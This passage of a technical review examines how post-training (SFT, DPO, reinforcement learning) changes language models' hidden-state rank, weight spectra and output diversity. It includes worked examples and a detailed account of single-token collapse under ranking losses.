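The relative positions of concepts can survive a whole post-training process. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) averaged models' hidden states over short passages about each of 21 emotions, including a neutral category, then compared the distances between emotions in base and instruction-tuned models. In five of six model families, the two sets of distances correlated at 0.92 or higher. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, whose base model had an anisotropy of 0.997, so high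 that Jeong considers cosine similarity comparisons unreliable.

Jeong attributes the changes in Gemma to RLHF, but he compares a base model with a finished one, so any SFT could also have contributed. His evidence of stability is also narrow. The 21 emotion averages span at most 20 dimensions once their common mean is subtracted, so a model could lose many other dimensions without changing the distances between emotions.

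### Weight matrices keep their singular values

The weights themselves show no sign of collapse. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared models before and after 29 steps of post-training, including SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. The models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they computed the singular value decomposition

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

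The matrix maps each input direction (a column of $V$) to an output direction (a column of $U$) and scales it by the corresponding singular value in $\Sigma$.

The singular values barely changed. The cosine similarity between their values before and after training stayed above 0.9999 at every step, though this figure depends mainly on the largest values. A stricter measure is the biggest change in any singular value, as a share of the matrix's largest one. Averaged over matrices, this was at most 0.03% for DPO and between 0.04% and 8.6% for SFT. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, changed by no more than 0.05% during DPO and by up to about 3% during SFT.

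DPO did so little to the singular values partly because it changed the weights very little overall. The DPO updates were between 0.03% and 0.7% of the weights' size, compared with 0.6% to 29% for SFT. Small updates can still affect performance, however. On a set of mathematics benchmarks, one DPO step improved a Qwen model's average score from 43.5% to 49.7%.

Qi and colleagues then tested whether the small changes in singular values were responsible for the gains. They removed the part of each update that rescales existing links between input and output directions, and kept the part that creates new links. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had clearly helped, the average score stayed within 4.3 percentage points of the fully trained model's. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its score fell from 49% to 29%, and it often got stuck reconsidering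 its answer.

In one comparison, SFT and reinforcement learning on matched data changed Qwen3-14B's weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The reinforcement learning update was about 8% of the weights' size, while four of the five other reinforcement learning runs from a base model produced updates of 0.5% or less. A mistake about the starting checkpoint could explain both the similarity and the unusually large update, because subtracting the wrong weights would add the same large difference to the SFT and reinforcement learning updates. The result needs checking before it can show that data matter more than method.

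Hidden states can change even when weight spectra remain stable. Suppose a matrix multiplies one input direction by 10 and another by 1, and the inputs have variances of 100 and 1 along those directions. The outputs then have variances of 10,000 and 1, and an effective rank of about 1. If training swaps the matrix's two input directions, its singular values stay 10 and 1, but both output variances become 100 and the effective rank rises to 2. Real updates rotate directions much less than this, but the effects can build up over dozens of layers. Qi and colleagues excluded activations from their study, so their results do not show whether Li or Liu and colleagues are right about hidden states.

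### Why the results differ

The choice of layer may explain part of the conflicting results on DPO. Li and colleagues measured the last layer, where a final normalisation step gives hidden states similar norms. If DPO gave the hidden states for a few texts much larger norms than the rest, those texts would dominate the covariance before normalisation and lower the effective rank. Normalisation would remove most of that effect. Effective rank could therefore fall in the layers that Das and colleagues highlight and still rise in the last layer.

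The two groups also used different summaries of the eigenvalues. Suppose hidden states have ten directions with a variance of 10 each, fifty with a variance of 1 and forty with a variance of 0.1. Their effective rank is about 37. If training doubles the variance of the middle fifty and cuts that of the weakest forty to 0.01, effective rank rises to about 45 even though the weakest directions have almost vanished. A measure of how fast the smallest eigenvalues disappear could therefore show contraction while effective rank shows expansion. This does not fully resolve the conflict, because Li and colleagues' decay exponent also indicated expansion during DPO.

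Evidence about where preference training acts is inconsistent. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) traces the effect to a single middle layer in one pair of small 16-layer models. The paper used lasso regression to relate changes in each layer's activations to gains in reward, and only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient. Lasso tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and discard the others, and changes in neighbouring layers are usually correlated. The regression may therefore exaggerate how localised the effect is, although experiments that transplanted activations between the two models also pointed to the middle layers.

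The conflicting results on SFT may depend more on which texts were measured. Liu and colleagues measured six kinds of text together, several of which were also in their training data. Training a model to separate code from refusals adds variance between those groups, and the averages of six groups can differ along at most five directions. Suppose hidden states vary equally in 100 directions, and training raises the variance in five of them from 1 to 10. Effective rank falls from 100 to about 66, even though the variance within each group is unchanged. Liu and colleagues note that a training stage can lower rank while making the kinds of text easier to tell apart, which fits this explanation. A set of ordinary web pages would show much less of this effect.

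Their hidden states also came from many token positions in each text, while Li and colleagues used only the last token. This could matter because safety training teaches a model to begin many refusals similarly, which might make its hidden states more alike at some positions than at others. The amount and variety of training data also differed, but even Liu and colleagues' general SFT stage lowered effective rank, so narrow data cannot be the whole explanation.

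The results are most consistent for reinforcement learning, where effective rank fell in both Tülu's RLVR stage and the controlled GRPO runs. For DPO, effective rank rose in the last layer of one model, while contraction has been reported in the late layers of several models. Researchers could test the proposed explanations on Tülu's public checkpoints by measuring every layer before and after DPO, separately for web pages and conversations, and by measuring the last layer both before and after the final normalisation.

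## Whether lower output diversity implies lower rank, or the reverse

Measuring every layer of Tülu could settle how DPO changes effective rank, but not how it changes the diversity of the model's responses. A model's outputs can become less diverse while its effective rank stays the same or rises, and its effective rank can fall without making its outputs less diverse. The two could still change together in practice if training tends to affect both.

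### Many prompts and one prompt

Researchers calculate effective rank from the hidden states of thousands of texts, but the next-token distribution for one prompt depends on only one hidden state. Take questions with one-token answers, where $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ is the answer. The entropy of all the answers pooled together splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$, the average entropy of the answers to a single prompt, measures per-prompt diversity. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much the answer depends on the prompt.

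Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts and 1,000 possible answers. A deterministic model always gives each prompt its own unique answer, while a random model picks uniformly from all 1,000 answers whatever the prompt. Pooled across prompts, the two models' answers have the same entropy, $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats (units of entropy based on the natural logarithm). The deterministic model has no per-prompt diversity, but its hidden states must differ between prompts. The random model has the maximum per-prompt diversity, yet it could have the same hidden state for every prompt.

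Training that makes answers depend more on the prompt and less on chance could therefore spread out the hidden states while reducing the diversity of responses to each prompt. This may be one reason effective rank rose in Tülu during SFT and DPO, though Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A model needs few dimensions to give different answers to different prompts. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough for a model to give the most likely next token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary. For example, suppose the unembedding vectors of 100 tokens are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. A hidden state of length 2,500 that points along one token's vector gives that token about 99% of the probability. The model can then give 100 different confident answers with an effective rank of 2.

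Training may not find such a solution. Godey and Artzi trained a model with 576-dimensional hidden states on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single token. In theory, two dimensions are enough, but the model failed to learn the language properly with the largest vocabularies at any learning rate they tried.

### Narrower outputs at the same rank

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens and a hidden state gives them logits of 1, 0 and 0. Their probabilities are 58%, 21% and 21%, and the entropy is about 0.98 nats. Multiplying the unembedding by 4 changes the logits to 4, 0 and 0. The probabilities become 96%, 2% and 2%, and the entropy falls to about 0.18 nats. The hidden states, and therefore their effective rank, stay the same.

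Multiplying the hidden states by 4 instead would have the same effect on the outputs. Every eigenvalue of the hidden states' covariance matrix would grow 16-fold, but each direction's share of the variance, and therefore the effective rank, would stay the same.

Real post-training does more than rescale logits. If training had only multiplied the logits of text-davinci-002, raising the temperature would have restored variety, but Janus found that it did not. But prompting, which involves no training, can also lower output diversity without lowering rank. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that prompting alone can make a base model's responses converge in the way that instruction-tuned models' responses do. The prompt does not alter the model's weights, so the effective rank of its hidden states on a separate, fixed set of texts does not change.

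Fortier and colleagues also ran controlled SFT experiments and found that the training data could reveal and amplify convergence but did not introduce it. They conclude that models probably learn this tendency in pretraining. This conclusion is compatible with the high diversity of Olmo 3's base model, because a base model can produce varied text under one prompt and uniform text under another.

### Lower rank without narrower outputs

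Effective rank depends on how much the hidden states vary along each direction, regardless of how strongly the unembedding amplifies that direction. Suppose hidden states vary equally in 100 directions, and the unembedding amplifies 50 of them 100 times as strongly as the other 50. If the weakly amplified directions disappear, effective rank falls from 100 to 50, but the logits lose only about 0.01% of their variance, so the next-token distributions barely change.

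Losing rank could make outputs more varied. If training removed the directions that distinguish French text from German text, the model would have to spread its probability over words from both languages. This would raise the entropy of its outputs, though the added variety would be useless.

When Li and colleagues removed OLMo 2 7B's highest-variance directions, its accuracy on SciQ changed little. This supports the general point that a direction's variance is a poor indicator of its importance. But removing those directions probably raised effective rank, because the remaining variance would have been more even. SciQ is also a multiple-choice test, so it cannot show whether the model's written responses would have stayed equally varied.

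### The softmax bottleneck

The best theoretical argument for a link comes from Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. Put the hidden states for many contexts in the rows of a matrix $H$, which has $d$ columns. The log-probabilities of every token in every context are then

$$\log P = HW^\top - c\,\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $c$ holds one normalising constant per context. The product $HW^\top$ has a rank of at most $d$, and subtracting the constants can add at most 1. The log-probability matrix therefore has a rank of at most $d+1$, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If the true matrix for a language has a higher rank than that, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context.

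Yang and colleagues conjecture that the true matrix has a high rank because the next word depends heavily on context. For example, "Korea" often follows "north" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history. They replaced the single softmax with a weighted average of several, which is not bound by the rank limit. On a standard set of news text, this reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 57.3 to 54.4 with a slightly smaller model.

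The same reasoning applies if post-training confines hidden states to fewer dimensions than the model has. If the hidden states vary in only $r$ dimensions around their mean, the log-probability matrix has rank at most $r+2$. With $r=1$, a single number would determine the whole next-token distribution. A severe representation collapse would therefore limit how the model's predictions could change with context.

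But this limit restricts how much the output distribution can vary between contexts, not how spread out it is in a single context. If a model gives every token the same probability in every context, its log-probability matrix has a rank of 1, but its per-prompt diversity is at its maximum. The limit also depends on ordinary rank, not effective rank. Hidden states with an effective rank of 20 can still vary slightly in all 4,096 dimensions, in which case the limit is no tighter than before.

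Two experiments suggest how many dimensions a model needs for good predictions. The 2024 paper *Why do small language models underperform?* restricted the rank of the output matrix on top of pretrained hidden states. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each, which differed only in the rank of the output matrix. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to match the loss that the rank-32 model reached after about 11 billion.

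Godey and Artzi attribute much of this gap to training, because the output matrix blocks 95% to 99% of the error signal's size before it reaches the earlier layers. Neither experiment measured whether the restricted models' responses were more alike. The experiments suggest that a large enough loss of rank would make predictions worse, regardless of its effect on diversity.

### Hidden states along a model's own text

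The link is closer when researchers measure hidden states on the model's own responses. With fixed weights, a hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so identical responses to a prompt produce identical hidden states. If sixteen samples contain only two different responses, their final hidden states form two points, which span one dimension after centring. The final hidden states of sixteen different responses could span up to 15 dimensions. Less varied text therefore reduces the number of dimensions here, even if the weights never change. Measuring hidden states on fixed texts excludes this effect.

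Viswanathan and colleagues found that texts with a higher intrinsic dimension also had more uncertain next-token predictions, and that this correlation appeared even in early layers. They explain it by arguing that softmax entropy rises with the dimension of the logits. That argument works only if the logits keep roughly the same scale, since multiplying the unembedding by 4 lowers entropy without changing the logits' dimension.

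Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, studied models that start to repeat themselves in long texts. They treated the log-probabilities at each step as a point $x_i$ and counted the share of pairs closer together than a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$C(\varepsilon) = \frac{2}{t(t-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\big(\|x_i-x_j\|<\varepsilon\big) \propto \varepsilon^{D}$$

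The exponent $D$ is the correlation dimension. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the share of close pairs if the points lie along a line and quarters it if they fill a surface. As the text became repetitive, $D$ fell sharply. It also fell when the researchers adjusted the temperature at every step to hold entropy at a low constant value, so falling entropy cannot fully explain the drop.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii then weakened the most persistent directions in the information that the model stores about earlier tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, the share of runs that avoided collapse rose from 8% to 56%. This is causal evidence that internal states help sustain repetition. It is weaker evidence about the fall in dimension, because repeated text produces similar log-probabilities anyway. Repetition within one long text also differs from similarity between separate responses, which is the usual problem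 after preference fine-tuning.

### Comparing the signs at each stage

The table compares effective rank in Tülu with two measures of output diversity. Huang and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token on trivia questions in a closely related Tülu model. Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance in Olmo 3, which the table shows as a change in percentage points of the base model's value.

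| Stage | Effective rank, Tülu | First-token entropy, Tülu | Embedding distance, Olmo 3 Think | Embedding distance, Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Rose | 3.6 → 2.8 | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | Rose | 2.8 → 2.2 | −4 | −23 |
| RLVR | Fell | 2.2 → 1.9 | +4 | −5 |

Effective rank in Tülu and diversity in Olmo 3 moved in opposite directions in five of the six comparisons. The exception is RLVR in Instruct, where both fell. This pattern doesn't show that higher rank causes lower diversity, because the models started from different base models and trained on different data. The rank measurements also come from fixed texts, and the diversity measurements from sampled responses.

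Some of the signs could also change under a different analysis. Counting only Instruct's second round of SFT, which raised diversity, would turn one of the five opposite signs into a match. In Olmo 3, the average changes from RLVR are small, but the changes on individual tasks are larger.

The two Tülu columns make a fairer comparison because the models share a base model and a recipe for SFT and DPO. Effective rank rose through both stages while first-token entropy fell. Lower entropy on trivia partly reflects greater confidence in facts, and first-token entropy does not measure how much whole responses vary. Still, we would expect rank to fall along with entropy if the two kinds of collapse were the same event.

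### Studies that measured both

None of the studies discussed here tracked both effective rank and the diversity of sampled responses through SFT and DPO in one model. Li and colleagues came close with an RLVR run in which effective rank and pass@256 both fell. Liu and colleagues also came close with repeated rounds of SFT, in which effective rank and logit entropy fell together and then partly recovered, but their paper documents those figures poorly.

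A third case points the other way. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied hyperfitting, in which a model trains on a small dataset until it has almost memorised the data. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, for 260 passes through 2,000 texts. They then generated text by always choosing the most likely token, and measured the type-token ratio, which is the number of different tokens divided by the total.

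| Model | Prediction entropy (nats) | Type-token ratio | Repeated token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.08 | 0.40 | 59% |
| Original at temperature 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Hyperfitted | 0.86 | 0.68 | 14% |

Hyperfitting cut entropy by more than half, but the participation ratio of the final layer's hidden states rose by about 81. The text also became less repetitive. Lowering the original model's temperature to match the entropy did not reduce repetition, because temperature never changes which token ranks highest. The hyperfitted model's top-ranked token differed from the original's at 43% of steps. On news text, the final layer's participation ratio rose by 21 to 65 in all four base models tested.

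This is direct evidence that entropy can fall without the number of dimensions falling. However, the participation ratio fell in TinyLlama's middle layers, so anyone who measured only those layers would have found both falling. Always choosing the most likely token gives only one response per prompt, so the experiment did not measure variety between samples. The effects of hyperfitting may also not carry over to DPO, because hyperfitting is an extreme form of SFT.

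### Erased or unexpressed?

If training only stops a model from expressing certain views by default, its hidden states can keep the distinctions behind those views, and effective rank need not fall. Verbalized sampling and other prompts recover some output diversity without further training, which suggests that at least part of the loss is a change in default behavior.

Dierking and colleagues examined cases where prompting failed. They distinguished cases where the model could not identify which answer fit the requested view from cases where it could but did not give that answer. After one-sided training, most failures were of the first kind, as they would be if training had erased the information. Both abilities returned after brief training on recognition questions. This could mean the information was still there, but the extra training may also have restored some of what was lost. If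 a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read information from hidden states, could separate the two views before that extra training, the information must have survived.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found that the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contain political information that the model's answers do not fully reveal. When asked which party's politician had written a tweet, the model was right 64.4% of the time. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, a probe of its hidden states scored the Republican one higher about 94.5% of the time. Tam notes that the two figures are not directly comparable, because many tweets have no partisan content and the model still had to name a party.

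Tam then steered the model by adding a vector along the probe's direction to its hidden states as it wrote. Steering one way made the model continue "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage, while steering the other way made it call the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". The model's position did not reverse on every prompt. For example, it argued against repealing Obamacare in both directions. It also attributed invented quotations to real politicians. The experiment shows that the model can still argue both sides, but not how much post-training removed, because Tam did not compare the model with its base version.

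A probe may find information that the model does not use. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) probed a model for four values, such as social justice, as it handled questions about climate change. The directions that best detected a value were almost perpendicular to those obtained by prompting the model to emphasise it. The paper calls the detecting directions causally inert, but its results contradict this, since steering with them worked about as well as uncorrected steering with the prompt-derived directions.

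Steering towards one value also tended to strengthen the others, because the prompt-based directions overlapped heavily. Pan, Barron and colleagues scored each method by how often judges saw more of the intended value in the steered response, minus the same figure for the other values. Correcting for the overlap raised the score from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. Even then, judges saw more of the intended value in the steered response in only 56.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. The views may be present in the hidden states, but this method gives users only weak control over them.

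Other interventions have had similar benefits and drawbacks. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, shifted the political leaning of instruction-tuned models in several languages. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) aims to make a model's samples differ by steering it. In *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback* (2025), steering with sparse autoencoders improved alignment with diverse perspectives using only 50 annotated samples, but it also produced more nonsense. The paper warns that steering can push hidden states outside the range the model learned in training, so a view that appears only under steering may be unreachable from an ordinary prompt.

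## Cases where hidden states and outputs fail together

Some changes in a model's hidden states ruin its outputs. In the best-documented case from preference training, the model ends up repeating a single token, whatever the prompt. The cause is a change in the average hidden state, which centred effective rank would not detect.

### A shift that a ranking loss barely registers

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues demonstrated the failure by training Llama-2-7B to rank responses about driving. Their data consisted of 5,383 lists of four responses, ordered by how severe the physical consequences would be. They scored each response $y$ by its average log-probability per token, $s(x,y)$, and used a ranking loss that extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to lists. For a single pair, the loss is

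$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)]\big)$$

Training succeeded by the usual measures, with the model ranking the best response first on 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But after three passes through the data, 96% of its samples had degenerated, and almost all of these repeated "textt", a token the base model had ranked far down its vocabulary.

Like DPO's loss, this one depends only on the difference between the scores, so it permits likelihood displacement. One way for both responses to become less likely is for training to add the same vector $\delta$ to every hidden state. To first order, this changes a response's score by $\langle g_y,\delta\rangle$, where $g_y$ is the average gradient of the score with respect to the hidden states. The loss responds only to the difference,

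$$\langle g_{y_w}-g_{y_l},\;\delta\rangle$$

This constrains $\delta$ along a single direction when averaged over the training data. Llama-2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so nearly every possible shift is only weakly constrained.

To measure the shift, the researchers ran the trained and base models on the same responses and split the difference between their final hidden states into two parts:

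$$h_t-h_t^{\text{base}}=\bar b+r_t$$

The common-mode offset $\bar b$ is the average difference over all positions and responses, and $r_t$ is the remainder at position $t$. Offsets computed separately for 900 responses pointed in almost the same direction, and preferred and rejected responses had similar offsets. Adding $\bar b$ alone to the base model's hidden states lowered the score of the preferred driving responses by 65.1 nats per token and that of the rejected ones by 65.2, so the two changes nearly cancel in the loss.

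The loss is insensitive to the shift, which explains why training doesn't correct it, but not what causes it. Training the same model only to imitate the preferred responses also produced a shared offset, with a length of 56 compared with 92 in the ranking run. That offset raised no token's logit by more than 3.4, and the model did not collapse. The ranking loss seems to determine the offset's direction. Raising one irrelevant token's logit everywhere is an easy way to make rejected responses less likely, even though it makes the preferred ones less likely too.

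### How one token takes over

The unembedding turns the offset into a fixed set of logit changes, $W\bar b$, which favours some tokens over others. Let $m_t$ be the gap between a token's logit and that of the base model's top token at position $t$, and let $g_t$ be the advantage that the offset gives the lower token. When only the offset acts, that token takes the lead once the ratio, which the paper calls the dose, exceeds 1:

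$$D_t=\frac{g_t}{m_t}>1$$

The tokens that eventually took over had typically started 17 to 39 nats behind the base model's first choice. With a gap of 20 nats, a token is about 500 million times less likely than the first choice. An offset of 10 nats still leaves it 22,000 times less likely, and the text looks normal, but an offset of 25 nats makes it about 150 times more likely. A steady internal drift can therefore end in a sudden collapse. In the closely tracked training runs, the token went from leading at under 10% of positions to leading at most of them within 100 to 300 steps.

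Across 510 snapshots of training, no single token led at more than half of positions when the median dose was below 1. But a higher dose did not guarantee collapse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose reached 2.75 for the word fragment "e", yet that token led at only 29% of positions and the text stayed nearly as fluent as the base model's.

Tokens with long unembedding vectors gain the most from a given offset. Many of these tokens are rare strings like "textt", but Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf" on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset.

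### Evidence that the offset causes the collapse

In the first of four tests of the offset's role, adding only the offset $\bar b$ to the base model's hidden states made the collapse token the top-ranked token at nearly every position of the rejected responses, while adding only the remainder $r_t$ rarely did.

In the second test, they subtracted the offset from the hidden states before computing the loss on rejected responses, so that pointing the offset at one token would not lower the loss. The offset kept most of its length but turned away from the vocabulary, and the driving model did not collapse. Subtracting the offset did not guarantee good text, though. In a separate UltraFeedback run with this change, two reward models scored the base model's response higher on about four in five prompts.

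In the third test, the researchers added the trained offset to an untrained copy of the base model as it generated text. The collapse token then dominated on every held-out prompt, while random vectors of the same length did not have this effect. When the researchers removed the part of the offset that pointed at the collapse token, the model collapsed onto a different token.

Subtracting half of $W\bar b$ from the collapsed model's logits during generation reduced the share of degenerate responses on 60 prompts from 100% to 0%. Lowering only the logit of "textt" left 22% of responses degenerate, because the next token favoured by the offset took its place. The repaired model wrote normally, but it still did not use the answer format in its training data because it had never learned that format.

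Together these tests are strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse. It is less clear how common the failure is outside the experiment. When trained on the driving data, 14 of 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters collapsed. Twelve collapsed onto a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". But only six of the 14 had collapsed after three passes through the data. Three others collapsed in runs of nine passes and five in runs of eighteen, both far more training than most DPO runs use. Two of the three lineages that did not collapse, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-mini, received at most nine passes.

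### Why textbook DPO stays healthy

The same offset appears under standard DPO but remains small. The table compares training runs on the same UltraFeedback pairs, all starting from the Llama-2-7B base model. The last column shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the base model's.

| Loss | Passes | Demand (nats per token) | Offset length | Median dose | Degenerate samples | Preferred to base |
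|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 3 | 42 | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | 3 | 42 | 79 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 3 | 2.4 | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 9 | 2.4 | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 3 | 0.3 | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 9 | 0.3 | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Demand is the gap between the two responses, in nats per token, at which the loss almost stops pushing them apart. The push from a logistic loss never reaches zero, but it falls to about 1% of its starting strength when the scaled gap reaches 5. With per-token scores and $\beta=0.12$, that happens at $5/0.12$, or about 42 nats per token. DPO sums the score over the whole response, so with $\beta=0.1$ and an average of 182 tokens, it happens at only $5/(0.1\times182)$, or about 0.3 nats per token.

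Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made almost no difference, so the reference model is not what protects DPO. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues attribute the protection to DPO's low demand. That fits the runs in the table, but their wider experiments suggest that something else matters too. They also ran DPO with values of $\beta$ down to 0.0003, where the same formula gives a demand of about 92 nats, and the dose still did not pass 1.

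Text can also break down without a dominant token, as it did under SimPO. After three passes, the SimPO model's samples were strings of unrelated words, which the count of degenerate samples missed because they did not repeat. Adding SimPO's offset to the base model did not reproduce this damage, so the offset does not fully explain how preference training ruins text.

Most developers run SFT before preference training, and that starting point looks safer. The researchers trained a public SFT version of Llama-3-8B for nine passes with SimPO's published settings, and no token came to dominate. The highest median dose stayed below 0.4. Quality still fell with overtraining. Two reward models scored the trained model higher than its SFT starting point on about 64% of prompts after three passes, but on only about a third after nine.

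Ranking accuracy did not reveal these problems. Across 17 UltraFeedback runs on Llama-2, models that ranked unseen responses more accurately tended to write responses that a reward model scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The offset often indicates trouble earlier, so it is a candidate for monitoring.

### Why centred effective rank cannot see a constant shift

Suppose training adds the same vector $b$ to all $M$ hidden states, so that $h_i'=h_i+b$. The mean moves by $b$ as well, and the two changes cancel:

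$$\bar h'=\bar h+b \quad\Rightarrow\quad h_i'-\bar h'=h_i-\bar h$$

$$\Sigma'=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i(h_i'-\bar h')(h_i'-\bar h')^\top=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top=\Sigma$$

Adding the same vector $b$ to every hidden state leaves the covariance matrix, and therefore the effective rank, unchanged, regardless of the length of $b$. A model could go from writing fluent text to repeating one token endlessly without any change in effective rank.

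Real training also adds the remainder $r_t$, which varies by position and could raise or lower effective rank. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues did not report effective rank, so the direction is unknown. Any change in it probably does not cause the collapse, because $r_t$ alone rarely produced the collapse. The proof also applies only at the layer where the shift is constant. The researchers measured the hidden states passed to the unembedding. A constant shift before the final normalisation would not stay constant after it, because normalisation rescales each hidden state differently.

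### Ordinary loss of variety is a different problem

A finished Olmo 3 assistant gives similar responses each time it sees a prompt, but it writes fluently and answers different prompts differently. The collapsed driving model produced the same token for almost everything, so its responses barely varied across prompts either. The ordinary narrowing seen in Olmo 3 also occurs under training that did not cause this collapse. SFT removed most of the diversity in one Olmo 3 line, but the driving model trained only to imitate responses developed no dominant token. Smaller offsets might contribute to ordinary narrowing, but the experiments did not measure how much responses to the same prompt varied.

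In a controlled experiment, *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* found that a model's outputs could lose variety while its hidden states kept the underlying information. Each token in the experiment's artificial sequences belonged to a class, and the pretrained model used a second hidden variable to choose among the tokens in a class. The model was then trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and the reward depended only on whether it chose the right class. After this training, it always chose the same token from each class, regardless of the preceding tokens. But the information about the second variable that mattered for predicting the next token could still be recovered from the hidden states at least 90% as well as before.

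A KL penalty of ordinary strength kept the model's choices dependent on the second variable. For GRPO, the penalty began to have this effect somewhere between $\beta=0.003$ and $\beta=0.02$. The variance devoted to the second variable often shrank, in some runs by a factor of a thousand, even when the information remained. The information disappeared almost completely only in a stress test that ran for 50,000 steps with very strong weight decay, which shrinks unused weights. Even then, the model lost only information that neither the reward nor next-token prediction required.

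### Loops that form during generation

Models can also fall into repetition with their weights fixed. The fall in correlation dimension that Du and Tanaka-Ishii observed in looping text comes from next-token log-probabilities, not hidden states, so their intervention gives better evidence about the model's internal state. During generation, each attention head stores a value vector $v_t$ for every token so that later tokens can draw on it. The researchers looked for directions $u$ along which these vectors barely change from one token to the next, as measured by

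$$\lambda(u)=\frac{\sum_t\langle u,v_{t+1}-\bar v\rangle\langle u,v_t-\bar v\rangle}{\sum_t\langle u,v_t-\bar v\rangle^2}$$

A value near 1 means that whatever the model stores along $u$ persists for a long time. As one text collapsed, the largest value in some layers rose towards 1 while the second largest fell towards 0, so a single persistent direction dominated. The researchers then weakened every direction with a value above 0.8 and left the faster-changing ones unchanged.

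Weakening the persistent directions raised the share of texts that avoided collapse from 8% to 56% at a temperature of 0.7. It also raised the share from 5% to 33% when the researchers adjusted the temperature to hold entropy at 1 nat per token. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen directions helped less, so the benefit depends on which directions are weakened.

For these percentages, Du and Tanaka-Ishii counted a text as collapsed when its correlation dimension fell to 8 or below, so they judged the intervention by the same geometric measure that motivated it. Quality ratings by language models showed no clear difference between texts generated with and without the intervention, but the ratings covered only texts that had not collapsed, at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. The main figures also come from one base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, continuing one text about the philosopher Heidegger.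 In a broader test on 60 texts, the intervention usually kept correlation dimension higher over 4,000 tokens.

The collapse here comes from the model conditioning on its own earlier text, and a low temperature makes it more likely. Post-training does not seem to be the cause, since the two instruction-tuned models in the study were slightly more resistant to collapse than the base model. Instruction-tuned models usually give less varied responses to a prompt, so looping within a text can decrease while similarity between texts increases.

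### Rank loss in deep reinforcement learning

The idea that losing rank harms behaviour comes from older research on agents that learn to play games and control simulated robots. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) studied networks that estimate the future reward from an action. They measured rank as the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of their total. On Atari games learned from a fixed dataset, rank fell to between 20 and 100 out of 512, and the agents generally played worse as it fell.

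The researchers traced the loss of rank to bootstrapping, in which a network learns from targets based partly on its own earlier estimates. Rank still collapsed when they restarted the network from scratch for each round of targets, but not when they replaced those targets with the total rewards agents had received. DPO doesn't bootstrap, because it trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so the finding gives little reason to expect DPO to lower rank.

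Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, found that rank collapsed most in games that seldom give rewards. In one run on a sparse-reward version of Pong, the agent made progress only after its rank had recovered. High rank seemed necessary for learning but did not guarantee it. The paper measures rank by counting singular values above a fixed threshold, so the measure falls to zero if all of a network's features shrink towards zero. But effective rank would not change if the features all shrank by the same factor.

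The closest precedent for RLHF is a study of PPO, an algorithm many RLHF systems use. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained small PPO agents and saw the rank of the network that chooses actions decline in five of six Atari games and seven of eight robot-control setups. In some runs, rank and performance collapsed together.

The failed agents chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation, because the units in the last hidden layer had stopped responding to the input. If $X$ is the situation and $Y$ is the action, by analogy with prompts and answers, $H(Y\mid X)$ was high and $I(X;Y)$ was zero. A collapse of rank can therefore make outputs more random, whereas mode collapse in language models usually means that outputs become less varied.

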